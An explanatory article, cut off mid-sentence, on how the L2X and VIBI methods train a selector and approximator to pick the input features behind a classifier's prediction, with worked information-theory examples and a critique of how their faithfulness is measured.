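# L2X and VIBI: how they learn to select the features behind a prediction, and how faithful the selections are

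## What does it mean to explain a prediction by selecting features?

L2X ("learning to explain") and VIBI ("variational information bottleneck for interpretation") explain single predictions of a trained classifier, a program that sorts inputs into classes. Given an input, such as a film review, and the label the classifier gave it, each method selects a few parts of the input, perhaps five or ten words, as the parts that mattered most for that label. *Learning to Explain* (Chen, Song and colleagues, 2018) introduced L2X. *Explaining A Black-box By Using A Deep Variational Information Bottleneck Approach* (Bang, Xie and colleagues, 2019) introduced VIBI, which keeps most of the L2X design. Bang, Xie and colleagues (2021) published a later version under the same title. Both groups wanted explanations that help people decide when to act on a model's output. Chen and colleagues name medicine,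 financial markets and criminal justice as areas where this need is pressing.

### The classifier and the parts of its input

In an invented example, a sentiment classifier reads the review "The plot is thin but the acting is superb" and returns a probability of 0.9 for "positive" and 0.1 for "negative", so its label is "positive". The classifier is the *black box*, the trained model whose predictions need explaining. L2X and VIBI use only its inputs and outputs, not its internal weights, so the same procedure works for a neural network or a random forest.

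A *feature* is one component of the input. The natural features of a review are its words, but a neural network represents each word as a list of numbers called an embedding. Chen and colleagues use 50 numbers per word in their film-review classifier. A person would learn little from being told that the 17th number of the ninth word was important. Bang and colleagues therefore group raw inputs into *chunks*, units that a person can recognise, and select or drop each chunk as a whole. A chunk can be a word, a phrase, a sentence or, in an image, a square patch of pixels.

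A *mask* records the selection. The example review has nine words. If the user asks for two of them (the number that both papers call $k$) and the method picks "acting" and "superb", the mask is

$$z = (0,0,0,0,0,0,1,0,1).$$

Multiplying the review by the mask keeps the 50 numbers of each selected word and sets the other 350 to zero. Each raw input $x_i$ becomes $t_i = x_i \times z_j$, where $j$ is the chunk that contains $x_i$. The two selected words stay in their original positions, and the masked review is as long as the full one, which matters because most networks accept only inputs of a fixed shape.

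Setting a word to zero is one way to simulate removing it. *Explaining by Removing* (Covert, Lundberg and Lee, 2020) shows that 26 explanation methods all simulate removing features, but in different ways. Some substitute neutral values, some average over the values the missing features might have had, and some train a separate model for each subset of features. L2X trains one additional network that takes inputs with some features missing.

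### One list per review

Feature selection is older than either method. It is usually global, meaning that an analyst looks for one set of features that helps prediction across a whole dataset, such as the thousand most useful words in the vocabulary. *Instance-wise feature selection* picks a separate small set for each input. "Superb" may explain the label of one review and "unwatchable" the label of the next, and neither word has to help explain the label of any other review.

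Most methods for explaining single predictions instead give every feature a weight, an approach called attribution. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) describes the result as a vector that distributes credit or blame for the prediction among the input features. In the example, it might assign +0.5 to "superb", −0.2 to "thin" and something close to zero to "the". A selected subset such as "acting, superb" doesn't show whether each word pushed the prediction up or down, or by how much. L2X and VIBI do compute a score for each chunk before selecting, but that score determines how likely the chunk is to be selected and is not a share of the predicted probability.

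The advantage of selecting a subset is that the method can judge it as a whole, whereas additive weights fit poorly when two words matter only together, as "not" and "bad" do in "not bad".

### Why train a network to do the selecting?

The best-known attribution methods compute each input's explanation from scratch. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) proposed LIME, which generates many variants of the review with some words missing, runs the black box on all of them, and fits a simple linear model to the outputs. The linear model's coefficients are the explanation. *A unified approach to interpreting model predictions* proposed SHAP, which uses the Shapley value from game theory. The Shapley value credits each player in a team with an average of what the player adds to the possible sub-teams. Kernel SHAP, the version that works for any model, estimates these values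 by sampling subsets of features and running the black box on each one.

According to Chen and colleagues, both methods need thousands of evaluations of the black box per input. Even at a thousand each, explaining 10,000 reviews takes ten million evaluations. Methods based on gradients are much faster, but they need access to the inside of the model. A trained selector can explain a review in a single forward pass, and it can treat the model as a black box even during training. Training the selector takes computation up front, which is worthwhile when there are many inputs to explain. Vo, Nguyen and colleagues (2022), in *An Additive Instance-Wise Approach to Multi-Class Model Interpretation*, add that LIME fits a separate explainer to every input and so cannot use information from other inputs, whereas a selector learns from the whole training set.

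L2X and VIBI both train two networks. The *selector*, which both papers call the explainer, takes the full review and scores every chunk; the $k$ highest-scoring chunks form the explanation. The *approximator* takes the masked review and returns probabilities for the labels. It is trained to match the black box's output on the full review, not the review's true sentiment. *Joint training* adjusts both networks together on one objective, so the selector learns to choose chunks that help the approximator match the black box.

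Training the selector requires an estimate of what the black box would output, on average, over all the reviews that agree with this one in the selected words, such as "acting, superb". Computing that average exactly is infeasible for a general model, so a second network, the approximator, learns to estimate it. LIME uses a single linear model both to select features and to approximate the black box, so that model must stay simple enough to read. When separate models do these jobs, the approximator can be a deep network, since nobody has to read it. But the selector is then a deep network too, so users get a list of words from one opaque model about another and need some way to check it.

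### Information in the selected words

Both methods define a good selection with three quantities from information theory. Let $Y$ be the label that the black box gives to a randomly drawn review. The *entropy* of $Y$ measures how uncertain the label is before anyone looks at the review:

$$H(Y) = -\sum_y p(y)\,\log_2 p(y).$$

If the black box labels half of all reviews positive and half negative, the entropy of its labels is 1 bit, the same as for a fair coin flip. The entropy falls to about 0.47 bits with a 90/10 split, and to zero if every review gets the same label.

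The *Kullback–Leibler divergence*, or KL divergence, measures how far one probability distribution $Q$ lies from another, $P$:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P\,\|\,Q) = \sum_y P(y)\,\log_2 \frac{P(y)}{Q(y)}.$$

The divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when the two distributions agree. If the black box outputs (0.9, 0.1) for the example review and the approximator outputs (0.6, 0.4), the divergence of the approximator's output from the black box's is 0.33 bits. Swapping their roles gives 0.45 bits, so the divergence, unlike an everyday distance, depends on the order of the two distributions.

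*Mutual information* measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. For the selected features $X_S$ and the label $Y$ it is

$$I(X_S;Y) = H(Y) - H(Y\mid X_S) = \sum_{x_S,\,y} p(x_S,y)\,\log_2\frac{p(x_S,y)}{p(x_S)\,p(y)},$$

where $H(Y\mid X_S)$ is the average uncertainty that remains once the selected features are known. The sum on the right is itself a KL divergence. It compares the real joint distribution of features and label with the distribution they would have if they were independent.

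Suppose a selector picks one word from each of 100 reviews. In 50 reviews the word is "superb", and the black box labels 45 of these positive. In the other 50 it is "dull", and the black box labels 45 of those negative. Half of all the labels are positive, so without the word the label has an entropy of 1 bit. With the word, the odds are 90 to 10, which leaves 0.47 bits. The mutual information is the difference, 0.53 bits, and the sum gives the same result: $0.9\log_2(0.45/0.25) + 0.1\log_2(0.05/0.25) \approx 0.53$. If the selector picked "the" from every review, the mutual information would be zero.

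Mutual information also handles features that matter only in combination. Toss two fair coins and let the label be "same" or "different". Either coin alone carries zero bits about the label, and the two together carry the full bit. (The papers write the logarithm without a base, which changes only the unit.)

L2X trains its selector to maximize the mutual information $I(X_S;Y)$, and VIBI adds a penalty for redundant selections. High mutual information means that the selected words predict the label well, but the black box may not have used them to compute it. For example, if nearly every review containing "superb" also contains "wonderful", and the black box responds only to "wonderful", then "superb" still predicts the label well.

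### Faithful and plausible explanations

*Faithfulness* is the degree to which the selected features are the ones the prediction depends on, and it is missing in the "superb" case. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020) defines it more broadly, as how accurately an interpretation reflects the model's true reasoning process. The paper separates faithfulness from *plausibility*, which is how convincing the interpretation is to people, and an interpretation can have either without the other.

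Suppose the classifier learned from its training data that reviews mentioning acting tend to be favourable, and it labels the example review "positive" because of "acting" alone. A method that returns "superb" is then wrong about the classifier, but nearly every reader would find it more convincing than the correct answer, "acting", and few would think to check it. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) treats the pursuit of plausibility in AI explanations as an ethical issue, because an explanation can persuade people whether or not it is faithful and whether or not the model was correct.

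Researchers can easily test plausibility by asking people, but they cannot test faithfulness directly, because nobody can observe a model's reasoning and compare it with the explanation. They rely on proxies instead, each with its own assumptions, and *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) still describes faithfulness as an open validation problem in which conclusions vary between tasks and models. Artificial data helps somewhat, because experimenters who write the rule that generates the labels know the relevant features in advance. They must still assume that the black box learned only that rule.

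### Four ways to score a selection

Most of the evidence about L2X and VIBI comes from four measures with easily confused names. The measures differ in who or what makes a prediction and in which version of the input is used to make it.

| Measure | Who or what predicts | Input to the prediction | Compared with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Post-hoc accuracy | The black box | Selected chunks, with all others at zero | The black box's label for the full input |
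| Approximator fidelity | The approximator | Input under a softened mask, with unselected chunks scaled down but above zero | The black box's label for the full input |
| Rationale fidelity | The approximator | Selected chunks, with all others at zero | The black box's label for the full input |
| Human accuracy | People | The selected words as text | Usually the black box's label for the full input |

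Post-hoc accuracy is the only one of the four measures that runs the black box on the selected features. For the example review, this means feeding the classifier "acting" and "superb", with zeros everywhere else, and checking whether it still predicts "positive". Vo and colleagues call this measure "faithfulness", but the name overstates what it shows. A classifier trained on whole reviews may react oddly to one that is mostly zeros, so agreement and disagreement are both hard to interpret. EVAL-X, a later test, replaces the black box with a separate model trained on randomly masked inputs.

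The two fidelity measures come from Bang and colleagues, and neither runs the black box on the masked review. They differ in the mask. Training by gradient descent needs quantities that change smoothly, so during training L2X and VIBI replace the mask's zeros and ones with values in between. "Superb" might get 0.97 and "plot" 0.01. Approximator fidelity uses these smooth masks; because they are random, Bang and colleagues draw twelve per input and average the predictions. But a network can learn to read a word even when it is multiplied by 0.01. Rationale fidelity closes this "narrow crack," as they call it, by setting every unselected chunk to exactly zero. If approximator fidelity is high and rationale fidelity is much lower, the approximator was probably using words outside the explanation.

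Human accuracy measures how well people can infer the sentiment of a review from the selected words alone. Chen and colleagues state their assumption that the key words convey an attitude towards the film. That makes the measure closer to a test of plausibility than of faithfulness, because people will answer "positive" on reading "superb" whatever the classifier relied on.

The procedure also varies between papers. Chen and colleagues show people ten words, compare their answers with the black box's labels, and leave out reviews that people judge neutral. Bang and colleagues show five words, use only reviews that the black box labelled correctly, and count "neutral" as a miss. Vo and colleagues also use only correctly labelled reviews, but they show ten words, score the answers against the true sentiment, and leave out the neutral ones. The treatment of neutral answers alone can change a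 score substantially. If 60 of 100 answers are right, 15 are wrong and 25 are neutral, human accuracy is 60% when neutral answers count as misses and 80% when they are left out.

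## How does L2X learn which features to select?

L2X trains its selector to pick the $k$ features that share the most information with the black box's label. That quantity can't be computed for a realistic classifier, so L2X uses the approximator to estimate it. Keeping or dropping a feature is also an all-or-nothing choice, which has no useful gradient, so L2X uses a softened random mask that lets gradient descent train the selector.

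### The objective

Let $x$ be an input with $d$ features, and let $\mathbb{P}_m(Y\mid x)$ be the probabilities that the black box assigns to the labels. A selector $\mathcal{E}$ of size $k$ maps each input to a set $S$ of $k$ features. The mapping may be random, so that the same review yields "acting, superb" 80% of the time and "thin, superb" otherwise. L2X looks for the selector that solves

$$\max_{\mathcal{E}}\ I(X_S;Y)\quad\text{subject to}\quad S\sim\mathcal{E}(X).$$

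L2X can train on unlabelled reviews because $Y$ is the black box's label, not the true one. The limit $k$ is essential because without it the whole review would always be an optimal selection. Chen and colleagues think the user should choose $k$, although it can also be tuned. Ellinson, Afshar and Cripps (2026), in *Hide&Seek*, consider it a key limitation that the user must fix $k$ in advance and use the same value for every input. With $k=10$, L2X selects ten words from a 20-word review and ten from a 400-word review.

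### What Theorem 1 claims

The objective is an average over all inputs, while a user wants an explanation of one prediction. Theorem 1 in the L2X paper connects them. According to the theorem, a selector reaches the maximum if it picks, for each input $x$ separately, the subset

$$S^*(x)=\arg\min_{S}\ \sum_{y}\mathbb{P}_m(y\mid x)\,\log_2\big(1/\mathbb{P}_m(y\mid x_S)\big).$$

Here $\mathbb{P}_m(y\mid x_S)$ is the black box's average output for label $y$ over all inputs that share the selected features of $x$. The sum weights each label by the probability the black box assigns to it given the full $x$.

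Chen and colleagues interpret the formula in terms of message length. In an efficient code, an outcome with probability $p$ takes $\log_2(1/p)$ bits. The formula gives the average length of a message that reports the label, when the labels follow the black box's output on the full review but the code is based on the selected words alone. Suppose the black box gives the example review a 0.9 probability of being positive. The average probability it gives is 0.88 over all reviews with "acting" and "superb" in the same positions, and 0.3 over all reviews with "plot" and "thin" in theirs. The message averages 0.472 bits with "acting, superb" and 1.615 bits with "plot, thin". The lowest possible average is 0.469 bits, for words that give exactly 0.9.

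By definition, no subset does better than $S^*(x)$ on the input $x$, so no selector does better than $S^*$ on average. Conversely, a selector that picks worse subsets on a non-negligible share of inputs has a lower average, so every optimal selector agrees with $S^*$ almost everywhere, apart from ties.

The result describes an ideal selector, but a real one is a network of limited size and may be unable to represent $S^*$. The formula also ignores any information carried by which words are selected. *Have We Learned to Explain?* (Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues, 2021) shows that a selector can use this choice to encode the prediction.

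### A lower bound in place of the mutual information

The mutual information splits into two terms:

$$I(X_S;Y)=H(Y)+\mathbb{E}\big[\log\mathbb{P}_m(Y\mid X_S)\big].$$

The entropy $H(Y)$ depends only on the black box and the data, so the selector can influence only the other term. L2X replaces the unknown average $\mathbb{P}_m(Y\mid X_S)$ with the approximator's estimate $\mathbb{Q}_S(Y\mid X_S)$. Jensen's inequality guarantees that the replacement never overstates the information:

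$$\mathbb{E}\big[\log\mathbb{P}_m(Y\mid X_S)\big]\ \ge\ \mathbb{E}\big[\log\mathbb{Q}_S(Y\mid X_S)\big].$$

The two sides of the bound are equal only if the approximator's estimate is exactly right. Otherwise they differ by the average KL divergence between the true average and the estimate. If the true average for "acting, superb" is 0.88 and the approximator outputs 0.7, the bound understates the value of those words by 0.13 bits.

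L2X then trains the selector and the approximator together to maximize $\mathbb{E}[\log\mathbb{Q}_S(Y\mid X_S)]$. This bound rises when the selector finds more informative words or when the approximator makes better use of the words it gets. A weak approximator can therefore lead the selector to choose words that are easy to use over words that carry more information.

Senetaire, Garreau and colleagues (2022) derive the same objective differently in *Explainability as statistical inference*. They treat the mask as a hidden variable in a statistical model of the labels, and show that training L2X can be seen as fitting such a model by maximum likelihood. In their scheme the approximator is a surrogate, a new classifier that imitates the black box, and Covert and colleagues also classify L2X as a surrogate method. L2X therefore scores words by how much they help the surrogate imitate the black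 box.

### One approximator for every subset

Each subset of features has its own conditional distribution, which is why $\mathbb{Q}_S$ has a subscript, and each distribution would ordinarily require its own model. A nine-word review with $k=2$ has 36 subsets. A 400-word review with $k=10$, the setting of the main film-review experiment, has about $2.6\times10^{19}$.

Chen and colleagues use a single network, $g_\alpha$, for all subsets of features. It receives the input with the unselected features set to zero and outputs a probability for each label. They assume that the features are continuous and that the black box's output varies continuously with them. A continuous feature almost never equals exactly zero by chance, so a zero marks an unselected feature, and one network can in principle respond differently to each subset.

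Some methods run the original classifier on masked inputs while they train the selector. Jethani and colleagues object that these inputs come from a different distribution than the classifier's training data, so its output on them is unreliable. L2X avoids this problem during training because its approximator learns from masked inputs. The objection still applies to post-hoc accuracy, which is measured by running the original classifier on masked inputs.

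### A random choice that gradients can pass through

The selector, written $w_\theta$, outputs one score per feature. Keeping only the $k$ highest-scoring features would block training, because a slight increase in the score of "thin" usually leaves the ranking, and therefore the mask, unchanged. The gradient is then zero and doesn't indicate which scores to raise.

There are several ways around this. REINFORCE, a technique from reinforcement learning, tries random subsets and makes the successful ones more likely, but its gradient estimates vary a lot from one sample to the next. Soft attention gives every feature a continuous weight, which makes training easy, but it never fully removes a feature. Chen and colleagues chose the *Gumbel-softmax trick*, citing evidence that its gradients vary less than REINFORCE's and that it pushes weights towards zero or one.

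The trick starts from an exact method for drawing one item at random. Suppose feature $i$ should come up with probability $p_i$. For each feature, draw a number $u_i$ uniformly between 0 and 1, turn it into noise $G_i=-\log(-\log u_i)$, and add the noise to $\log p_i$. The feature with the largest sum is a correct random draw. As Xie and Ermon (2019), in *Reparameterizable Subset Sampling via Continuous Relaxations*, explain, this separates the randomness from the scores: once the noise is fixed, the outcome is a deterministic function of the scores. Taking the largest sum is still an all-or-nothing step, so the trick replaces it with a smooth version called the softmax. If $s_i$ is the sum for feature $i$, the softmax gives that feature the weight

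$$C_i=\frac{e^{s_i/\tau}}{e^{s_1/\tau}+\dots+e^{s_d/\tau}}.$$

The result $C$ is a *Concrete vector*. Its entries are positive and sum to one, and the temperature $\tau$ controls how close the vector is to having a single 1 and zeros elsewhere.

For example, four features might have probabilities 0.5, 0.3, 0.15 and 0.05, with random numbers 0.4, 0.7, 0.2 and 0.5. The noise values are then 0.09, 1.03, −0.48 and 0.37, and adding the log-probabilities gives −0.61, −0.17, −2.37 and −2.63. Feature 2 has the highest total, so it is selected in this draw, although feature 1 was more likely. At $\tau=0.1$, the value that Chen and colleagues use throughout, the Concrete vector is (0.013, 0.987, 0.000, 0.000). At $\tau=1$ it would be (0.35, 0.54, 0.06, 0.05), which hardly counts as selecting a feature. Xie and Ermon note that a higher temperature makes the gradients less noisy, but that the networks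 may then optimize something far from the real objective.

To select $k$ features, L2X draws $k$ Concrete vectors independently from the same scores and takes the largest value in each position:

$$V_i=\max_{j=1,\dots,k} C_i^{\,j}.$$

If $k=2$ and the other draw selects feature 1 with a vector of about (1, 0, 0, 0), the mask is $V=(1.000, 0.987, 0.000, 0.000)$. L2X multiplies each feature by its entry in $V$ and passes the result to the approximator.

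### When the mask holds fewer than $k$ features

Because the draws are independent, they can pick the same feature more than once. In the example, two draws coincide with probability

$$0.5^2+0.3^2+0.15^2+0.05^2=0.365,$$

so 36.5% of the masks hold one feature instead of two. (These figures treat each draw as all-or-nothing, which is close to the truth at a low temperature.) Feature 1 is missing only if both draws miss it, so the mask includes it with probability $1-0.5^2=0.75$. The table compares L2X with a scheme that never draws the same feature twice.

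| Feature | Probability in a single draw | Chance of inclusion in L2X | Chance of inclusion without repeats |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 75.0% | 82.9% |
| 2 | 0.30 | 51.0% | 66.9% |
| 3 | 0.15 | 27.8% | 37.2% |
| 4 | 0.05 | 9.8% | 13.0% |
| Average number of features in the mask | | 1.64 | 2 |

Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their scheme selects at most $k$ features, and they accept this because independent draws are easier to soften. Even a selector that has correctly settled on two features can do no better than give each a probability of 0.5, and its two draws then coincide half the time. With ten draws from ten equally weighted words, a training mask holds about 6.5 different words on average, and only about one mask in 2,800 holds all ten. The approximator therefore learns mostly from smaller selections than the one the user gets.

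Xie and Ermon proposed a replacement sampler that adds noise to each score once and takes the top $k$ noisy scores, which rules out repeats. They illustrated the difference with the review "read the book forget the movie". L2X could have kept all six words, since the limit was ten, but it dropped some, and the classifier's confidence fell from 0.93 to 0.52. The new sampler kept the whole review.

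On average the effect was small. When Xie and Ermon changed only the sampler, post-hoc accuracy rose from 90.7% to 91.7% for ten words and from 82.9% to 83.2% for one sentence. Selecting one sentence takes a single draw, which cannot produce repeats, so the 0.3-point gain there must have another cause, such as chance or the choice of temperature. Some of the one-point gain for ten words may also be due to chance.

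*Gradient Estimation with Stochastic Softmax Tricks* (2020) compares the two samplers on beer reviews, using subset precision, the share of selected words that lie in passages people had marked as relevant. For selections of five words, L2X's sampler scored higher with the simpler of two models (48.7% against 43.9%) but lower with the more complex one (76.6% against 79.4%). The number of words selected mattered more than the choice of sampler. With the complex model, L2X's precision fell from 76.6% at five words to 62.6% at fifteen.

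Xie and Ermon's sampler avoids repeats but still softens the mask. *Revisiting Score Function Estimators for k-Subset Sampling* (2024) points out that the sampler therefore has biased gradients, as the Gumbel-softmax trick does. *SIMPLE* (Ahmed, Zeng and colleagues, 2022) instead runs the network on exactly $k$ features and softens only the gradient calculation, using each feature's exact probability of inclusion. It reports lower bias and variance, and better results on learning to explain.

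### Training the networks and producing an explanation

With the softened mask in place, the objective becomes

$$\max_{\theta,\alpha}\ \mathbb{E}_{X,\zeta}\left[\sum_{y=1}^{c}\mathbb{P}_m(y\mid X)\,\log g_\alpha\big(V(\theta,\zeta)\odot X,\ y\big)\right],$$

where $\theta$ and $\alpha$ are the weights of the selector and the approximator, $\zeta$ is the Gumbel noise, $c$ is the number of labels, and $\odot$ multiplies the mask and the input entry by entry. Maximizing this expression is the same as minimizing the cross-entropy between the two models' outputs, a standard loss for training classifiers. If the black box outputs (0.9, 0.1) and the approximator (0.6, 0.4), the loss is 0.80 bits. Of this, 0.47 bits is the black box's own uncertainty, which no selection can remove, and 0.33 bits is the divergence between the two outputs.

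A training step goes as follows:

1. Take a small batch of unlabelled inputs and record the black box's output on each full input.
2. Run the selector to get a score for every feature.
3. Draw fresh noise, form $k$ Concrete vectors for each input and combine them into a mask.
4. Multiply the input by the mask and run the approximator on the result.
5. Compute the loss and adjust the weights of both networks to reduce it.

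The noise distribution does not depend on either network's weights, so the gradient can pass from the loss through the approximator and the mask back to the selector. Chen and colleagues use the RMSprop optimizer with a step size of 0.001 in every experiment.

To explain a new prediction, L2X runs only the selector and returns the $k$ features with the highest scores. It adds no noise at this stage, so the same input always gets the same explanation. If L2X selects ten words, the user can't tell from the explanation whether the tenth scored far above the eleventh or barely above it.

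### Tests on artificial data

Chen and colleagues first tested L2X in 2018 on four artificial datasets, with labels generated by rules they wrote. The features are random numbers, mostly drawn from a standard normal distribution. In each dataset, the probability of label 1 is proportional to the exponential of the expression below.

| Dataset | Expression | True features | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
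| XOR | $X_1X_2$ | 1 and 2 | L2X, DeepLIFT and SHAP did best |
| Orange skin | $\sum_{i=1}^{4}X_i^2-4$ | 1 to 4 | All methods came close to the optimum; L2X and LIME were the most stable |
| Nonlinear additive | $-100\sin(2X_1)+2\lvert X_2\rvert+X_3+e^{-X_4}$ | 1 to 4 | L2X did best |
| Switch | Orange-skin rule on features 2 to 5 or additive rule on features 6 to 9, depending on $X_1$ | 1 and the four features in use | L2X did best |

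The black box for each dataset was a network with three hidden layers, and "Learning to Explain" judges from its error rate that it had learned the right features. The selector had two hidden layers and the approximator three, and $k$ equalled the number of true features. The comparison included LIME, Kernel SHAP and three methods that need access to the network's internals. Saliency uses the size of the output's gradient with respect to each feature, and a method the paper calls Taylor multiplies that gradient by the feature's value. DeepLIFT compares the input with a reference input and traces the difference in output back to the features.

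The score was the median rank of the true features, computed for each of 10,000 validation samples. With four true features, the best possible median is 2.5, which a method gets by ranking them 1, 2, 3 and 4, but also by ranking them 1, 2, 3 and 10. The switch dataset has five true features, including the control-flow feature $X_1$, which decides which other features matter. The best median there is 3, and a method can reach it even if it ranks $X_1$ last, so the score cannot show whether L2X found $X_1$.

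The additive dataset has a different weakness. As printed, its sine term ranges from −100 to 100, while the other three terms usually add up to a few units. The label therefore depends on $X_1$ alone for nearly all inputs, but methods score better for ranking all four features highly. L2X's lead on this dataset is weak evidence that it finds the features the black box uses. The XOR result is more convincing because L2X ranked both features highly even though neither one alone gives any information about the label.

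Chen and colleagues also timed each method on 10,000 samples, using one Nvidia Tesla K80 graphics processor. L2X produced explanations fastest. LIME and Kernel SHAP were the slowest, and L2X took much less time than either, even counting its training time.

### Tests on film reviews and handwritten digits

The other experiments, also from 2018, used real data and small networks of that period as black boxes.

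| Black box | Selection | Post-hoc accuracy | Human accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional network reading words | 10 words | 90.8% | 84.4% |
| Hierarchical LSTM reading sentences | 1 sentence | 84.9% in the paper's table, 84.4% in its text | 77.4% |
| Convolutional network reading digits | 4 of 49 image patches | 95.8% | Not measured |

The film reviews come from the Large Movie Review Dataset (IMDB), with 25,000 reviews for training and 25,000 for testing. An average review has 231 words, so ten words are about 4% of it. The first black box processes three neighbouring words at a time and classifies 90% of the test reviews correctly. The selector combines a local part, which uses each word's surroundings, with a global part, which summarizes the whole review. The much simpler approximator averages the embeddings of the words, weighted by the mask, and passes the average through a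 layer of 250 units. Averaging discards word order, so the approximator cannot distinguish "not good, just long" from "good, not just long", whereas the black box can.

When the black box received only the ten selected words, it repeated its original label on 90.8% of the reviews. This is a meaningful check because L2X trains the selector to help the approximator and never runs the black box on masked reviews during training. The figure is hard to judge, though, because Chen and colleagues report no score on the real data for other explanation methods or for ten random words. Guessing would match about half the labels if the two classes are equally common.

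To measure human accuracy, Chen and colleagues asked workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk to judge the sentiment of 500 test reviews from the selected words, and averaged several workers' answers for each review. The average judgement matched the black box's label in 84.4% of cases. They note that this is higher than the 83.3% that an earlier paper found for people reading the full reviews, and conclude that the selected words can help people understand the model. The comparison is loose because they left out neutral answers, which favours L2X.

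The second film-review experiment treats each sentence as a chunk. The black box is a hierarchical LSTM, which uses one recurrent network to turn each sentence into a vector and another to read the sequence of vectors. It also classifies about 90% of the reviews correctly. L2X picks one sentence from each review, which has 10.7 sentences on average, and the black box gives that sentence the same label as the full review in about 84 to 85% of cases. People agreed with the black box's label in 77.4% of cases, again excluding neutral answers. One sentence usually contains more words than the ten selected in the other experiment, but those words all come from one part of the review. If a review praises the acting in one sentence and condemns the plot in the next, both may be needed to explain the label.

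For the image test, Chen and colleagues trained a network to tell 3s from 8s in MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. It reached 99.7% accuracy. They divided each 28 × 28 pixel image into 49 patches of 4 × 4 pixels. The selector scores the patches, and L2X applies each patch's mask value to all 16 of its pixels. When L2X kept only four patches, about 8% of the image, the network gave the same answer as on the full image in 95.8% of the 1,984 test cases. Chen and colleagues say that L2X captures most of the informative patches, especially those that distinguish a 3 from an 8. They base that judgement on what a person would look for in the two digits, since the experiment did not independently record which pixels the network relied on.

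## What does VIBI add to L2X?

VIBI keeps L2X's selector, approximator and softened random mask, and the user still sets the number of chunks, $k$. It adds one term to the objective, a penalty on the information a selection carries about the input. Bang and colleagues argue that L2X's objective favors comprehensive explanations, meaning those sufficient to predict the black box's label, but does not account for briefness. The penalty should make VIBI's selections less redundant than L2X's at the same $k$.

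### The information bottleneck

The penalty comes from the *information bottleneck*, a principle that Tishby, Pereira and Bialek proposed in 2000. *Caveats for Information Bottleneck in Deterministic Scenarios* (Kolchinsky, Tracey and Van Kuyk, 2018) describes the method as looking for an intermediate variable $T$ that shares little information with an input $X$ and a lot with a second variable $Y$. If $X$ is a film review and $Y$ is the black box's label for it, $T$ is like a note about the review from which a colleague has to guess the label. A good note reveals the label and as little else about the review as possible.

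The two aims conflict, so the method scores each way of writing notes by its information about the label minus $\beta$ times its information about the review. Suppose longer notes convey 0.9 bits about the label and 6 bits about the review, while shorter notes convey 0.8 and 3 bits. The longer notes score higher at $\beta=0.01$ (0.84 against 0.77), but the shorter notes score higher at $\beta=0.1$ (0.5 against 0.3).

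Taken strictly, this principle doesn't produce explanations. If the black box labels half of all reviews positive, a note that just gives the label conveys the full 1 bit about the label and only 1 bit about the review. No note that conveys the full bit about the label can be more compressed, but this one doesn't explain why the black box chose that label. VIBI rules out such notes by requiring every note to be a masked review. In the 2021 version of the paper, Bang and colleagues concede that working with chunks departs from the strict theory, in which a good explanation is the most compressed one. They accept this because people can read the result.

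### VIBI's objective

Let $x$ be a review, $z$ the mask, $t$ the masked review and $y$ the black box's label. VIBI looks for the selector that solves

$$\max\ I(t;y)-\beta\,I(x;t),\qquad t=x\odot z.$$

The first term measures how well the selected chunks predict the label. The second is the penalty, weighted by $\beta$. With $\beta=0$, only the first term remains, and VIBI has the same objective as L2X. Bang and colleagues describe L2X as this special case and list its results in the $\beta=0$ column in their supplement.

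VIBI has two ways to keep explanations short. The number $k$ limits how many chunks the selector picks, exactly as in L2X, and the penalty is meant to prevent repetition among them. Bang and colleagues give the example of a film review that uses the word "great" many times. The explanations "great, great" and "great, thought-provoking" both contain two chunks, so limiting $k$ does not favor either one. According to the paper, "great, great" has higher mutual information with the review and therefore a larger penalty, so VIBI should select "great, thought-provoking".

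### Two bounds and a loss

Neither of the mutual information terms in the objective can be computed for a realistic classifier. *Deep Variational Information Bottleneck* (2016) addresses the same problem for neural networks in general by replacing the objective with a lower bound that gradient descent can maximize. VIBI adapts this solution, with one bound for each term.

The bound on the first term is the same as in L2X, except that the approximator's estimate is now written $q(y\mid t)$. The derivation's one assumption is that the selection depends on the label only through the review. This holds because the selector's only input is the review.

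The supplement also states a stronger condition, $p(y\mid t,x)=p(y\mid t)$, which means that the rest of the review adds no information about the label once the selected words are known. This condition is false for most selections. Wieczorek and Roth (2019) point out that derivations of the deep information bottleneck assume both conditions at once, which can restrict the possible solutions. They propose a lower bound that avoids this restriction. The stronger condition does no harm in VIBI because the final bound doesn't use it.

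For the second term, Bang and colleagues move from the masked review $t$ to the mask $z$:

$$I(x;t)\ \le\ I(x;z)+H(x)\ \le\ \mathbb{E}_x\big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p(z\mid x)\,\|\,r(z)\big)\big]+H(x).$$

Here $p(z\mid x)$ is the selector's distribution over masks for the review $x$, and $r(z)$ is a reference distribution that is the same for every review. The entropy $H(x)$ of the reviews is a constant, so training can ignore it. What remains is the loss, written here as a quantity to maximize:

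$$\frac{1}{nL}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{l=1}^{L}\Big[\log q\big(y_i\mid x_i\odot z_i^{(l)}\big)-\beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p(z\mid x_i)\,\|\,r(z)\big)\Big].$$

The sums run over $n$ inputs and $L$ softened masks per input, which VIBI draws with the same Gumbel-softmax scheme as L2X.

Neither version of the paper specifies $r(z)$. The simplest choice would be a uniform distribution, which gives every chunk the same probability. For the nine-word review "The plot is thin but the acting is superb", a selector that gives "acting" and "superb" a probability of 0.5 each would have a divergence of $\log_2 9-1\approx2.17$ bits per draw. At $\beta=0.1$, the value in the paper's main results, the penalty would be 0.22 bits, compared with zero for a selector that scores all nine words equally.

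VIBI's networks also differ somewhat from those in L2X. For film reviews, Bang and colleagues' selector is a bidirectional LSTM, a recurrent network that reads the text in both directions, and their approximator is a convolutional network. The black box is a hierarchical LSTM with 87% test accuracy. For handwritten digits, all three networks are convolutional. The selector's last layer returns a 7 × 7 grid of scores, one for each patch of 4 × 4 pixels, and the approximator has more filters than the black box it imitates (32 and 64 in its two convolutional layers, against 10 and 20).

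### What the bound leaves out

The loss penalizes $I(x;z)$, the information in the choice of positions, as a substitute for $I(x;t)$, the information in the masked review. Neither version of the paper discusses how good a substitute it is, but the proof in Bang and colleagues' supplement is enough to work it out. Its steps are

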